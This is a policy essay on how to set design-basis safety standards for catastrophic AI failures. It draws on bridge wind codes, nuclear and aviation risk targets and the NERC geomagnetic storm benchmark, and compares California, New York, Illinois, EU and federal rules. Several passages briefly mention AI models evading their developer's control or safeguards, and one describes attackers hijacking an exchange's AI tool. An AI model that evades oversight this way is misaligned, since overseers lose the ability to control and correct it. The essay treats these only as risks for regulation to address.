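# Setting safety standards for catastrophic AI failures with almost no historical data

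## What a design-basis standard is and why AI is a hard case

Regulators of dams, power grids and nuclear plants have to decide how severe an event a system must survive, and often nobody has recorded an event that severe. They usually define a design-basis event, a severe event that the builder or operator must show the system can withstand before the regulator accepts it as safe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its glossary entry *Design-basis accident*, describes the nuclear version as a postulated accident that a plant must come through with the equipment and structures that protect the public still intact. "Postulated" means that the accident need not have happened anywhere. Any event that is more severe, or of a kind the standard did not include, is a beyond-design-basis event, and meeting the standard gives no assurance that the system would survive it.

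Governments now face the same problem with artificial intelligence. They want developers to guard against failures that could kill many people or wreck essential services, but they have almost no record of such failures to help them work out how severe a test should be.

### The six parts of a standard

A design-basis standard consists of six separate decisions. The regulator names the harm to prevent, picks a severity measure (the quantity that expresses how strong an event is), and sets a reference level, which is the value of that measure the system must be designed for. The regulator then describes the event in enough detail for an engineer to do calculations, and sets a performance test, which states the condition the system must meet during the event. The sixth decision sets a margin of extra strength to cover errors in the other choices, and a procedure for revising them.

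Wind on a bridge is a simple case. On 28 December 1879 the Tay Bridge in Scotland fell in a gale while a train was crossing it, and everyone aboard died. The designer, Thomas Bouch, had used the lowest wind pressure anyone recommended to him, 10 pounds per square foot, when French and American engineers were using 40 to 50, according to *Wind Theory*, an account of the disaster's engineering. Two of the inquiry's three members reported that the Board of Trade, the ministry that oversaw railways, had no requirement on wind pressure and that the engineering profession had no understood rule either (the passage is reproduced in The Open University's *Conclusion of the BoT enquiry*). They asked the Board to establish one. In June 1881 the minister was still waiting for a committee's report on the matter, according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament.

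Later in the 1880s, engineers designed the Forth Bridge using a rule of 56 pounds of wind pressure per square foot, applied to twice the area of girder facing the wind. According to an account of the bridge's construction on Electric Scotland, its engineer, Benjamin Baker, checked the doubling by hanging cardboard models from a ceiling and swinging them through still air. He never found an effective area above 1.8 times the front surface, so the rule overstated the load by at least a tenth. In one March gale, his wind gauges measured 31 pounds per square foot on a small plate but 19 on a nearby board of 300 square feet, apparently because the strongest gusts were brief and local. Both readings could be right, so a rule needs to specify both the pressure and the area over which it acts to fully define its severity measure.

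The current American rule for highway bridges, which state highway officials adopted in 2015, settles these matters explicitly. The table draws on two descriptions of it: *AASHTO LRFD* (2016), a column in the trade magazine *ASPIRE*, and *New AASHTO Wind Load Provisions for Completed Bridges and Bridges During Construction* (2016), a set of slides by Wassef, the engineer who led the underlying research.

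| Part | Wind on a US highway bridge |
|---|---|
| Harm | Structural failure of the bridge |
| Severity measure | Speed of a three-second gust, in miles per hour |
| Reference level | The gust speed that the wind has a 7% chance of exceeding in 50 years, read from a map |
| Description of the event | A gust 33 feet above open country, with adjustments for height, terrain and angle |
| Performance test | Without traffic, the bridge must carry its own weight and the full gust; with traffic, a gust of 80 mph |
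| Margin and revision | A multiplier on the wind force, 1.4 before 2015 and 1.0 since; a committee of state officials votes on changes |

The revision in the last row moved the allowance for wind from the margin into the reference level. Before 2015, most designers assumed a 100 mph wind almost everywhere and multiplied its force by 1.4. The revision dropped the multiplier and required designers to assume a very rare gust instead. Anyone comparing the two standards by their margins alone would wrongly conclude that the rule had been weakened.

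A formula based on settled physics then converts the severity measure, gust speed, into a load on the bridge. The pressure in thousands of pounds per square foot is 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ × V² × K × G × C, where V is the gust speed in miles per hour, K adjusts for height and terrain, G for gust effects and C for the drag of the bridge's shape. For a 115 mph gust on an ordinary girder bridge no more than 33 feet high in open country, K and G are 1 and C is 1.3, which gives 44 pounds per square foot.

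### Return periods

"A 7% chance in 50 years" is another way of giving a return period, the average time between events at or above a given severity. An event with a return period of T years has a chance of 1/T in any one year. The chance of at least one such event in n years is therefore 1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ. For a return period of 700 years and a span of 50 years, this is 6.9%, or about 7%, the bridge rule's figure.

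A structure that stands for a century has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of experiencing its 100-year event. In *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, the US Geological Survey (USGS) puts the chance over a 30-year mortgage at 26%. The agency discourages the phrase "100-year flood" because people think it means such floods come on a regular schedule. It would expect about ten such floods in a thousand years of records, some 15 years apart or less and others 150 years or more.

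The arithmetic holds only if each year has the same chance and one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. The assumption that the process stays the same over time is called stationarity. It fails for rivers when towns pave over their catchments or the climate shifts, so a flood that had a 1% chance a generation ago may have a different chance now.

### Worst-case and probabilistic standards

Under a worst-case standard, which engineers call deterministic, the system must withstand the most severe event that experts judge credible, with no stated probability. American reactor safety began with this approach because the committee that reviewed new designs from 1947 could not risk learning from accidents. "The trials had to be on paper," its chairman, Edward Teller, recalled in an NRC history. The committee had each designer imagine the worst plausible mishap, soon known as the "maximum credible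 accident", and show that the reactor could prevent or mitigate it. For natural hazards, the NRC's rule starts from the most severe event on record for the site and its region and adds a margin because that record is short and inaccurate. Deciding what is credible is difficult. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Going Beyond the 'Design-Basis Event'* cites the NRC's task force on the 2011 Fukushima accident, which found that the plant's design had assumed too optimistic a tsunami and had not taken full account of the historical record. In New Orleans, the planner of the flood defences left some historic hurricanes out of the calculations as outliers.

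Under a probabilistic standard, the regulator first chooses a yearly probability and then identifies the event that matches it. The bridge rule works this way, as do the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) wind maps for buildings, which use return periods from 300 to 3,000 years depending on the building's risk category. Certain liquefied natural gas plants must be designed for a 10,000-year wind. Science can't determine which probability to choose. The USGS explains that the US government based its flood insurance programme on the 1% flood in the 1960s because it seemed a fair balance between protecting the public and regulating too strictly. A regulator can also let the permitted harm depend on the probability. The Farmer curve, an early nuclear criterion that appears in the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, set the largest acceptable radioactive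 release from an accident according to the accident's probability.

A probabilistic standard depends on an accurate estimate of probability. American wind maps use data from more than 500 weather stations with at least 15 years of readings each, according to STRUCTURE's *Lost in Load Factors*. Even with at least 7,500 station-years of data, engineers still have to extrapolate to estimate a 700-year gust.

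Two kinds of uncertainty remain even then. One is chance variation: someone who knew the exact probability of every flood still could not say whether a big one will come next year. The other is lack of knowledge about the probabilities themselves. On the Big Piney River in Missouri, the USGS is 90% sure that the 1% flood would reach a height somewhere between 20.6 and 22.85 feet. The 1% describes chance and the range of heights describes ignorance. More years of measurement will narrow the range, but they will not make the river any more regular. (The range is also wider than it looks, since it corresponds to flows of 36,600 and 56,400 cubic feet per second.)

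Uncertainty about AI catastrophes comes mostly from lack of knowledge. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a review that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, that specialists dispute both the numbers and the structure of the scenarios they describe. An estimate of "one in a thousand per year" for such an event would look just like a flood probability, but it would have no record of measurements like those from river gauges to support it.

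### Why AI is harder than storms or earthquakes

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train these models. They use them in their own products and sell access to other firms, which build them into their own software. Some developers also publish models for anyone to run. Developers therefore don't know most of the settings in which their models will operate. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, regard this as a basic obstacle. Both specialize in the safety of critical systems such as aircraft controls. In that field, a system's hazards lie in its surroundings, so nobody can judge a component's safety without knowing where it will be used.

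They nonetheless propose design-basis events as a way to handle an endless list of possible scenarios, either as justified worst cases that bound the possibilities or as distributions of events. In such a standard, the equivalent of the wind might be a determined attempt to get a model's help with a biological weapon, or a model that acts against its operator's instructions. The equivalent of the bridge would be the model together with the safeguards and staff around it. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be difficult to list enough of these events to cover the possible scenarios. Four features of AI make this harder than it is for natural hazards.

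AI hazards have no agreed measure of severity. Engineers express a magnetic storm's threat to a power grid in volts per kilometre and an earthquake's threat to a reactor in ground acceleration. Wind codes average over different periods (an hour in Canada, ten minutes in Europe, three seconds in the United States), but they all measure wind speed. Deaths and dollars, the units in some AI statutes, measure the damage an event causes rather than the load it puts on safeguards. Scores on standard tests of AI ability are available before an event, but Jackson and colleagues consider them useful mainly for showing that a capability exists, and poor evidence of how likely or how harmful its use would be. Developers have also set capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, but most are defined in words, such as "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon.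 No formula converts any of these measures into the load on a safeguard, as one does for wind speed and the pressure on a structure.

Frontier models also change within months. The American bridge rules before 2015 could still use parts of a method from a 1953 report because the wind of 1990 was much like the wind of 1953. A year of trouble-free operation by AI models is evidence about those models, with the tools and users they had that year, and a more capable successor may behave differently. Jackson and colleagues caution that improvements can suddenly shift the probabilities of harm, which rules out the stationarity that return periods depend on.

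Some failures involve people who adapt to the safeguards. Unlike a storm, an attacker who finds one route closed will look for another. Bloomfield and Rushby note that even users with no bad intent use systems in ways the designers never imagined. Security engineers have an established counterpart to the design-basis event, the design-basis threat, which specifies an attacker instead of a storm. It helps describe the event but is less help in estimating its probability, because the frequency of successful attacks depends partly on the defence that the standard is supposed to specify. Jackson and colleagues add that in some loss-of-control scenarios the AI system itself evades the safeguards.

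Lastly, no physical law limits the harm an AI failure can do. The size of a fault limits the earthquake it can produce, and the force of wind grows slowly as gusts get rarer. According to Wassef, going from a 700-year gust to a 1,400-year gust would raise the load on a bridge by 8%. The researchers left that adjustment out of the rule because it would have implied an accuracy that wind estimates lack. They could safely do so because a regulator who picks the wrong return period for wind makes a fairly small mistake. The range of possible AI failures is open-ended, and nobody can say whether a failure half as likely as the one in the standard would be 8% worse or a thousand times worse. Bloomfield and Rushby also point out, about everyday AI as much as extreme cases, that a minor fault can become intolerable when the same model repeats it on a vast scale.

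## What current AI rules count as a catastrophe and how much risk they accept

Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have written rules about AI catastrophes without waiting for a record of them. The American states began with the size of the harm. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The full text, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), adds that the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model did at least one of these things:

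- gave expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The single-incident condition leaves out harm that builds up across incidents. A model that carried out a thousand separate thefts of $10 million each would cost its victims $10 billion without causing a catastrophe as the Act defines it. The Act also excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

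New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used the term "critical harm", but an amendment replaced it with California's definition, including the same casualty and damage figures (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers the three laws very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois also requires audits. These audits must be annual and independent (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), but the requirement doesn't start until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

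The figure of 50 people seems to be a political compromise. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 gives the threshold as more than 100 people, and New York's original bill also used 100, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Both states later halved the number but kept the $1 billion limit. If lawmakers considered harm at the two limits equally bad, they valued each death or serious injury at about $20 million, but they may never have made the comparison.

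The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains no such figures. It uses the term "systemic risk" for a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread widely, and significantly affects the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025), which developers can sign to help show they comply with the Act, names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. Three resemble the American causes, and the fourth is harmful manipulation of people. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the European approach also covers infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental damage.

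| Rule | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Causes covered | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 in one incident | More than $1 billion in one incident | Weapons help; cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight; evading control | None ("foreseeable and material") |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | None ("foreseeable and material") |
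| Illinois SB 315 | Modelled on California and New York | Modelled on California and New York | Modelled on California and New York | Modelled on California and New York |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | No figure | Weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; other systemic risks the developer identifies | None; developers set their own criteria |

### The federal bills and Anthropic's draft

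Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet standards set by the government.

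The SAFE AI Act comes closest to providing for a reference level. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Officials and companies would still have to work out the numerical limits, and most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

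The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, used the familiar thresholds. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on that version, the Act's strongest provisions, including the emergency powers, applied only where one incident might cause 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in property damage. The commentary's guess is that the drafters set the thresholds as low as they thought they could.

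Anthropic used the same numbers in its own draft bill. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for the government to have more power to block risky models than current law or the bills in Congress provided. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of the bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

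The word "imminent" matters more than the numbers. California's "material" risk could include a small chance of a very large disaster, while an "imminent" risk must be both likely and close in time. A model with a 1% chance each year of helping to kill thousands of people would arguably pose a material risk but not an imminent one. Neither word specifies a probability, so a judge would have to decide case by case how likely the disaster must be.

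Critics attacked both the threshold and the procedure. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that causing $999 million in damage and killing 49 people apparently wasn't a problem. The same objection applies to any cut-off, and nobody can forecast a disaster precisely enough to distinguish 49 deaths from 51. The complaints about procedure are more serious. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would give no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI objected that evaluators could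 certify themselves and would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes and disputes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino wrote that the thresholds came directly from California law and did not shield companies from liability, but that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. Cimino wanted courts to act quickly on blocking models, as they can on urgent workplace dangers, while guarding against abuse of a substantial power. Mowshowitz answered that a court can weigh the costs and benefits of ordinary workplace dangers, but a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards. Anthropic also promised to rewrite the part of the draft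 that would override state laws.

Lowering the threshold from 50 people to 10 would have changed little, because the Commerce Department would still have had to prove that the danger was imminent.

### What the rules leave to developers

Under the state AI laws, developers know what to avoid but not what events to design for, how to check their designs or how small a chance of failure is small enough. Bridge engineers would be in much the same position if the American rule for highway bridges required only that a bridge not contribute to the deaths of more than 50 people. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks and decides whether to release a model. The developer chooses the thresholds and the tests. It must follow its own framework and must not mislead the public about it, but the law does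 not specify any event that the model and its safeguards must withstand.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, describes the dilemma behind the California lawmakers' approach. A government that acts too early may lock in measures that don't work, and one that waits may leave people exposed. The Act therefore relies on companies, which hold most of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the supporting evidence, so that later rules can draw on it. This is a sensible way to gather information, though meanwhile two companies could accept very different levels of risk and both comply. The Act requires a state agency to review its definition of a frontier model each year, but not its definition of catastrophic risk.

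The EU Code goes further than the American laws and has most of the parts of a design-basis standard. For each systemic risk, the developer writes scenarios for how the harm might happen. It then tests the model, gathers other evidence, builds a risk model from the scenarios, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It compares the result with acceptance criteria that it wrote beforehand. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must respond, for example by adding safeguards or holding back the model.

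For the four named risks, the Code requires developers to include risk tiers in their acceptance criteria. Developers must define the tiers by what a model can do, though they may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level, so that the developer has described a more dangerous stage before reaching it. The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for tests that understate a model's abilities, improvements after the assessment, and people getting around safeguards.

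The Code lets each developer decide how many scenarios to write and in how much detail, where each tier begins, and how large a margin is appropriate. The developer may estimate probability as a percentage or with a word such as "unlikely". It must justify its choices to the European AI Office, which enforces the rules and could challenge a poor justification, but the Code gives officials no number to hold the company to. One developer could accept a 1-in-100 chance of a mass-casualty attack while another insisted on 1 in 100,000, and officials could not tell from the Code alone which was wrong.

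### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The Code asks for tiers based on capabilities, a practice it adopted from the companies. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at a model that could give novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 could. A model that reached this threshold needed stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI had in mind the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is a much larger harm than the one in the state laws.

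A capability threshold has a practical advantage because a company can test a model for an ability before anyone has misused it, without knowing how many people want to build a weapon or how often they would succeed. The company can also act when the tests are inconclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, although it hadn't established that it had.

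But risk depends on more than a model's ability. Two models might score the same on a biology test while one runs behind filters and account checks and the other is free for anyone to download and alter. The second is more dangerous, but both fall on the same side of the threshold. A threshold also doesn't specify how well the safeguards must work once a model crosses it, so "stronger safeguards" could mean stopping 90% of misuse attempts or 99.9%.

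*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) made an early case for stating the acceptable risk directly. Its example is a rule that an AI system must not increase, by more than a given number of percentage points, the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Such a rule makes the value judgement explicit and lets people compare the risks of AI with other risks that society regulates. It also lets the developer choose the most effective way to reduce the risk, such as limiting the model's abilities, restricting who can use it or improving the defences of likely targets.

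The same paper concedes that risk thresholds are much harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably. A company under pressure to release a product could adjust its many assumptions until the estimate fell below the limit. The paper therefore recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions about particular models. It regards regulators as the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

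The combination is useful even when the estimates are poor, because it can expose gaps in the evidence that a capability threshold alone would not. Suppose a regulator will accept a 1-in-100,000 chance each year that a model helps someone cause a mass-casualty attack, and expects ten serious attempts a year to misuse it. Each attempt may then have no more than about a one-in-a-million chance of success. If the company has tested its safeguards against only 200 attempts, its tests fall far short of proving that the model meets this limit.

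### Accepted risks in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators in other industries have published the figures that AI rules lack. Under European and American system safety guidance for large passenger aircraft, any failure likely to kill many people should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains the reasoning in its guidance *AMC 25.1309*. Historically, aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes, and about a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one serious accident per ten million flight hours from all system failures combined. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and divided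 that limit by a hundred to get the limit for each.

Regulators therefore got the one-in-a-billion figure by dividing an accident rate by a rough guess. They had that rate because aircraft had crashed often enough to measure it. The number of failures the figure allows also depends on its unit. At one in a billion per flight hour, a given failure would occur about once in 20 years in a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year. If the same limit applied to each request to an AI model, a service answering a billion requests a day would be allowed about one catastrophe a day.

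The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014) sets two levels for the annual chance that accidents at a British nuclear site will kill any particular person living nearby. A new plant should at least keep that chance below 1 in 10,000. Once it is below 1 in 1,000,000, inspectors don't normally press for further improvements. Between the two levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until any further step would cost far more than it was worth.

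These figures don't transfer directly to AI either. They limit the risk to individuals near one plant, but a widely available AI model could put almost everyone at risk. A risk of one in a million a year for each of eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, too many to call negligible. The British principles also set a separate target for accidents that kill 100 or more people, which fits AI better. Its upper level is 1 in 100,000 a year for each site, and its lower level is 1 in 10 million.

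That target attaches a probability to a number of deaths close to those in the AI laws, which keep the two separate. An AI model with a 1% chance each year of causing such a disaster would be at a thousand times the upper British level. SB 53 would require its developer to describe and manage the risk, but it sets no limit that 1% would exceed. A legislature could adopt the British figures, but it would have to decide whether they applied to each model, each company or the whole industry, and it would need a credible way of checking whether they were met. Nuclear engineers can at least break a plant down into parts, such as pumps and valves, whose failure rates they have measured.

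### Would the Binance theft count?

A recent crime shows how the definitions might work in practice. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...*, 2026). A Futurism report (2026) on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. Security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI (The Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, 2026).

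The theft easily meets California's size requirement. The loss was more than six times the loss threshold, it appears to have come from a single incident, and SB 53 counts intangible property, which should include cryptocurrency. It is much less certain that the theft meets the other conditions. The tool must have run on a model above the Act's training threshold, so an otherwise identical theft through a smaller model would not count.

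Theft and cyberattacks count under the Act only if the model acted with no meaningful human oversight. The hackers may have been supervising the tool closely, and the Act doesn't make clear whether a criminal's supervision counts. A prosecutor could argue instead that the model evaded the control of its user, Binance, but a hijacked tool has arguably not evaded anyone. The drafters seem to have had in mind a model that acts on its own or helps a weapon-maker, and this case fits neither well.

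The law also requires the model to have contributed materially to the harm, which Segal's argument doesn't settle. The hijacked tool contributed materially if it gave the thieves access they could not otherwise have got, even though all the other steps were conventional, but it may have made little difference if they had another way in. An investigator would need Binance's internal records to find out whether they did.

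The company that developed the underlying model would probably make the first decision, if it was a frontier developer. SB 53 requires such a company to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Financial loss alone qualifies only if it results from a catastrophic risk as the Act defines it, so the developer would have to work through all the questions above about a tool that another firm built, using evidence which that firm holds. Binance, as a mere user of a model, has no duty to report. The Office reviews developers' reports and also accepts reports from the public. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a violation, and a court would then decide what the Act's words mean. New York has given oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the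 RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. That office could read the same definition differently.

The theft would be easier to include under the EU rules. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads "directly or indirectly" to serious harm to property, with no minimum sum. A hijacking could therefore qualify without being a malfunction, although officials would still have to decide whether the tool's part in the theft led to the loss. Anthropic's draft lists cyberattacks among its causes, but it would have helped only if an evaluator or the Commerce Department had recognized an imminent danger beforehand. The thieves spent months preparing and exploited a weakness in how one customer had set up its tool, so an evaluator who examined only the model might have found nothing to report.

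## How the benchmark geomagnetic storm was defined

American electricity companies were once as free to decide how to prepare for magnetic storms as AI developers now are to decide how to handle catastrophic risks. No reliability standard covered such storms when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the country's main power grids, ordered one in May 2013. In Order 779, FERC named the harm to prevent, a failure that spreads uncontrollably across the grid, and called for a "benchmark" storm against which companies would test their systems. It left the strength of that storm to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body that writes and enforces standards for the grids of the United States, Canada and part of Mexico. In the United States, NERC's standards need FERC's approval.

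The drafters had little experience to draw on. A storm in March 1989 had blacked out Quebec, and the most famous storm on record, the Carrington event of 1859, struck before power grids existed. They still produced a standard, TPL-007, that put a number on almost everything, and FERC's public proceedings record the reasons for those numbers and the objections to them.

### How a solar storm drives current through a transformer

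A magnetic storm begins when the sun throws out charged particles, which take between 17 and 96 hours to reach the Earth, according to FERC's *Reliability Standard for Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events* (2016). The particles disturb the Earth's magnetic field, and the change creates an electric field along the ground, which engineers call the geoelectric field and measure in volts per kilometre (V/km). The geoelectric field is stronger when the magnetic field changes faster and where the rock conducts electricity poorly.

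A few volts across a kilometre of ground would do no harm, but the voltage adds up along a transmission line. A 200 km line parallel to an 8 V/km field has 1,600 volts driving current along it. Many large transformers have windings wired to the earth, which completes the circuit. Current rises through the transformer at one end of the line, flows along the line, goes down through the transformer at the other end and returns through the ground.

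The extra voltage is small compared with the hundreds of thousands of volts on the line. It does damage because it pushes in one direction for seconds or minutes, while the grid's own current reverses 120 times a second. The steady push magnetizes the transformer's iron core until, during half of each cycle, the core can't be magnetized any further. NERC's *Benchmark Geomagnetic Disturbance Event Description* (2016) describes the effects. Within seconds, the transformer draws extra reactive power, which the grid needs to hold up its voltage, and distorts the current with unwanted frequencies called harmonics. Harmonics can also cause protective switches to disconnect healthy equipment when the grid most needs it, and if enough equipment is disconnected, the voltage collapses over a wide area. Parts of the transformer also heat up over 5 to 20 minutes, which may damage it.

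The drafters measured storms by the geoelectric field, in volts per kilometer (V/km), because an engineer who knows the field can calculate the current in each power line from the line's length, direction and resistance. They could instead have used Dst, an index that averages magnetic readings from four low-latitude observatories. Researchers have used Dst to compare storms as far back as 1859, but it does not correspond directly to the current in a power line. The record for the geoelectric field is much shorter, because NERC found few magnetic recordings from before the 1980s that were accurate enough to calculate the field, and none from 1859.

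### From magnetic readings to 8 V/km

The drafters set the return period at 100 years. They argued mainly that utilities already designed power lines for the wind and ice expected once in 50 years, so a 100-year storm was consistent with normal practice and somewhat stricter. They did not calculate how much a continental blackout would cost or how small its probability ought to be. The comparison is also loose, because a magnetic storm can affect a whole continent at once, while an ice storm brings down lines in one region. Over 50 years, a grid has about a 39% chance of experiencing at least one 100-year storm. The design gust in the American bridge rule has a 7% chance of occurring over the same period, and that rule protects only one bridge at a time.

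The drafters used readings taken every ten seconds from 1993 to 2013 by IMAGE, a chain of magnetic observatories in northern Europe. From these 21 years of data, they had to estimate the worst storm in a hundred years. The data include the severe storm of October 2003 but not the one that blacked out Quebec, the best-known grid failure from a magnetic storm, which happened four years before the period began.

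These calculations need the geoelectric field, which magnetic observatories don't measure, so the drafters calculated it using a model of the ground. They chose Quebec's, which has five layers. The top 15 km is highly resistive rock, and the material below 350 km conducts thousands of times better. Geologists understood this structure relatively well, and resistive ground produces high field values. The reference storm therefore combines Scandinavian magnetic records with Canadian rock, and nobody has measured its electric field anywhere. Each utility later adjusts the figure for its own ground, which makes this mismatch less important.

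Averaging had a much larger effect. During a severe storm, the field in a small area can be two or three times as strong as the field nearby. The drafters sorted the observatories into four groups, each covering a square about 500 km wide, and averaged the field across each group. If an area is divided into 25 equal parts, with a field of 20 V/km in one and 8 V/km in the rest, the average is only about 8.5 V/km, so averaging almost erases the local peak.

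NERC defended the averaging on the grounds that the standard was meant to prevent voltage collapse. Voltage collapses when transformers over a large region draw too much reactive power together, and a narrow peak affects too few of them to cause this. To check, the drafters divided a 500 km square of a North American grid into 25 smaller squares, multiplied the field in each in turn by 2.5, and calculated the resulting currents throughout the grid. Each time, the peak noticeably changed the current in only a small set of transformers. This supports averaging as a way to estimate the total load on a grid. It doesn't show that the grid could withstand losing the few transformers under the peak, which would depend on what they supplied.

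The choice of area depends on what the standard is meant to prevent, so more data could not have settled it. A regional average is a sensible measure for preventing a regional voltage collapse, but it smooths out the local peaks that engineers need to know about if the standard is also meant to stop individual transformers from overheating.

The drafters set the reference level using statistics and some judgment. They plotted how often the averaged field had reached each strength and extended the curves by eye to once in a century, which gave a range of about 3 to 8 V/km, and they chose the top of that range. Fitted statistical models gave a lower figure, with an upper 95% limit of 5.77 V/km. NERC cited this as support for 8 V/km, which leaves a margin of nearly 40% above that limit.

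A peak value is enough to calculate voltages but not heating, because a transformer may survive a brief surge and fail under a weaker one that lasts longer. The drafters therefore needed a record of how a storm rises and falls. They used readings from Ottawa during the storm of 13 and 14 March 1989 and scaled them up to a peak of 8 V/km, a value they did not derive from that storm. The Ottawa readings generally gave more conservative estimates of heating than records of the October 2003 storm did.

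### Scaling the storm to a place

The figure of 8 V/km applies at a geomagnetic latitude of 60°, measured from the Earth's magnetic poles instead of the geographic ones. A utility elsewhere adjusts it with a formula:

E = 8 × α × β

E is the peak geoelectric field in V/km, α adjusts for latitude and β for the local ground. NERC approximates α as 0.001 × e^(0.115 × L), where L is the geomagnetic latitude in degrees, and keeps it between 0.1 and 1. Its worked example is a utility at 45.5° north, which corresponds to a geomagnetic latitude of 55° and an α of 0.56. If the ground is like Quebec's, β is 1 and the utility must prepare for 8 × 0.56 × 1, or about 4.5 V/km. If the ground conducts less well and β is 1.17, the highest value in NERC's table, the utility must prepare for 5.2 V/km.

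Latitude can change the result tenfold. At 40° or below, the latitude factor α is 0.1, so a utility on Quebec-like ground would prepare for only 0.8 V/km. NERC derived α from major storms since the late 1980s, and the formula assumes that a 100-year storm would weaken towards the equator in the same way. FERC questioned this assumption because a simulation by Ngwira and colleagues suggested that a storm like that of 1859 would push strong fields further towards the equator. It also cited Gaunt and Coetzee, who had reported damage to twelve transformers in South Africa, far from either magnetic pole, during the 2003 storm. NERC replied that the simulation was immature and that the cause of the South African failures was unclear. FERC approved the latitude factors but ordered more research on them.

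The ground factor is also rough. The US Geological Survey, whose models NERC had used, told FERC that representing a large region by a single column of rock layers was a "gross simplification". The standard lets a utility substitute a better model of its own ground if it can justify one.
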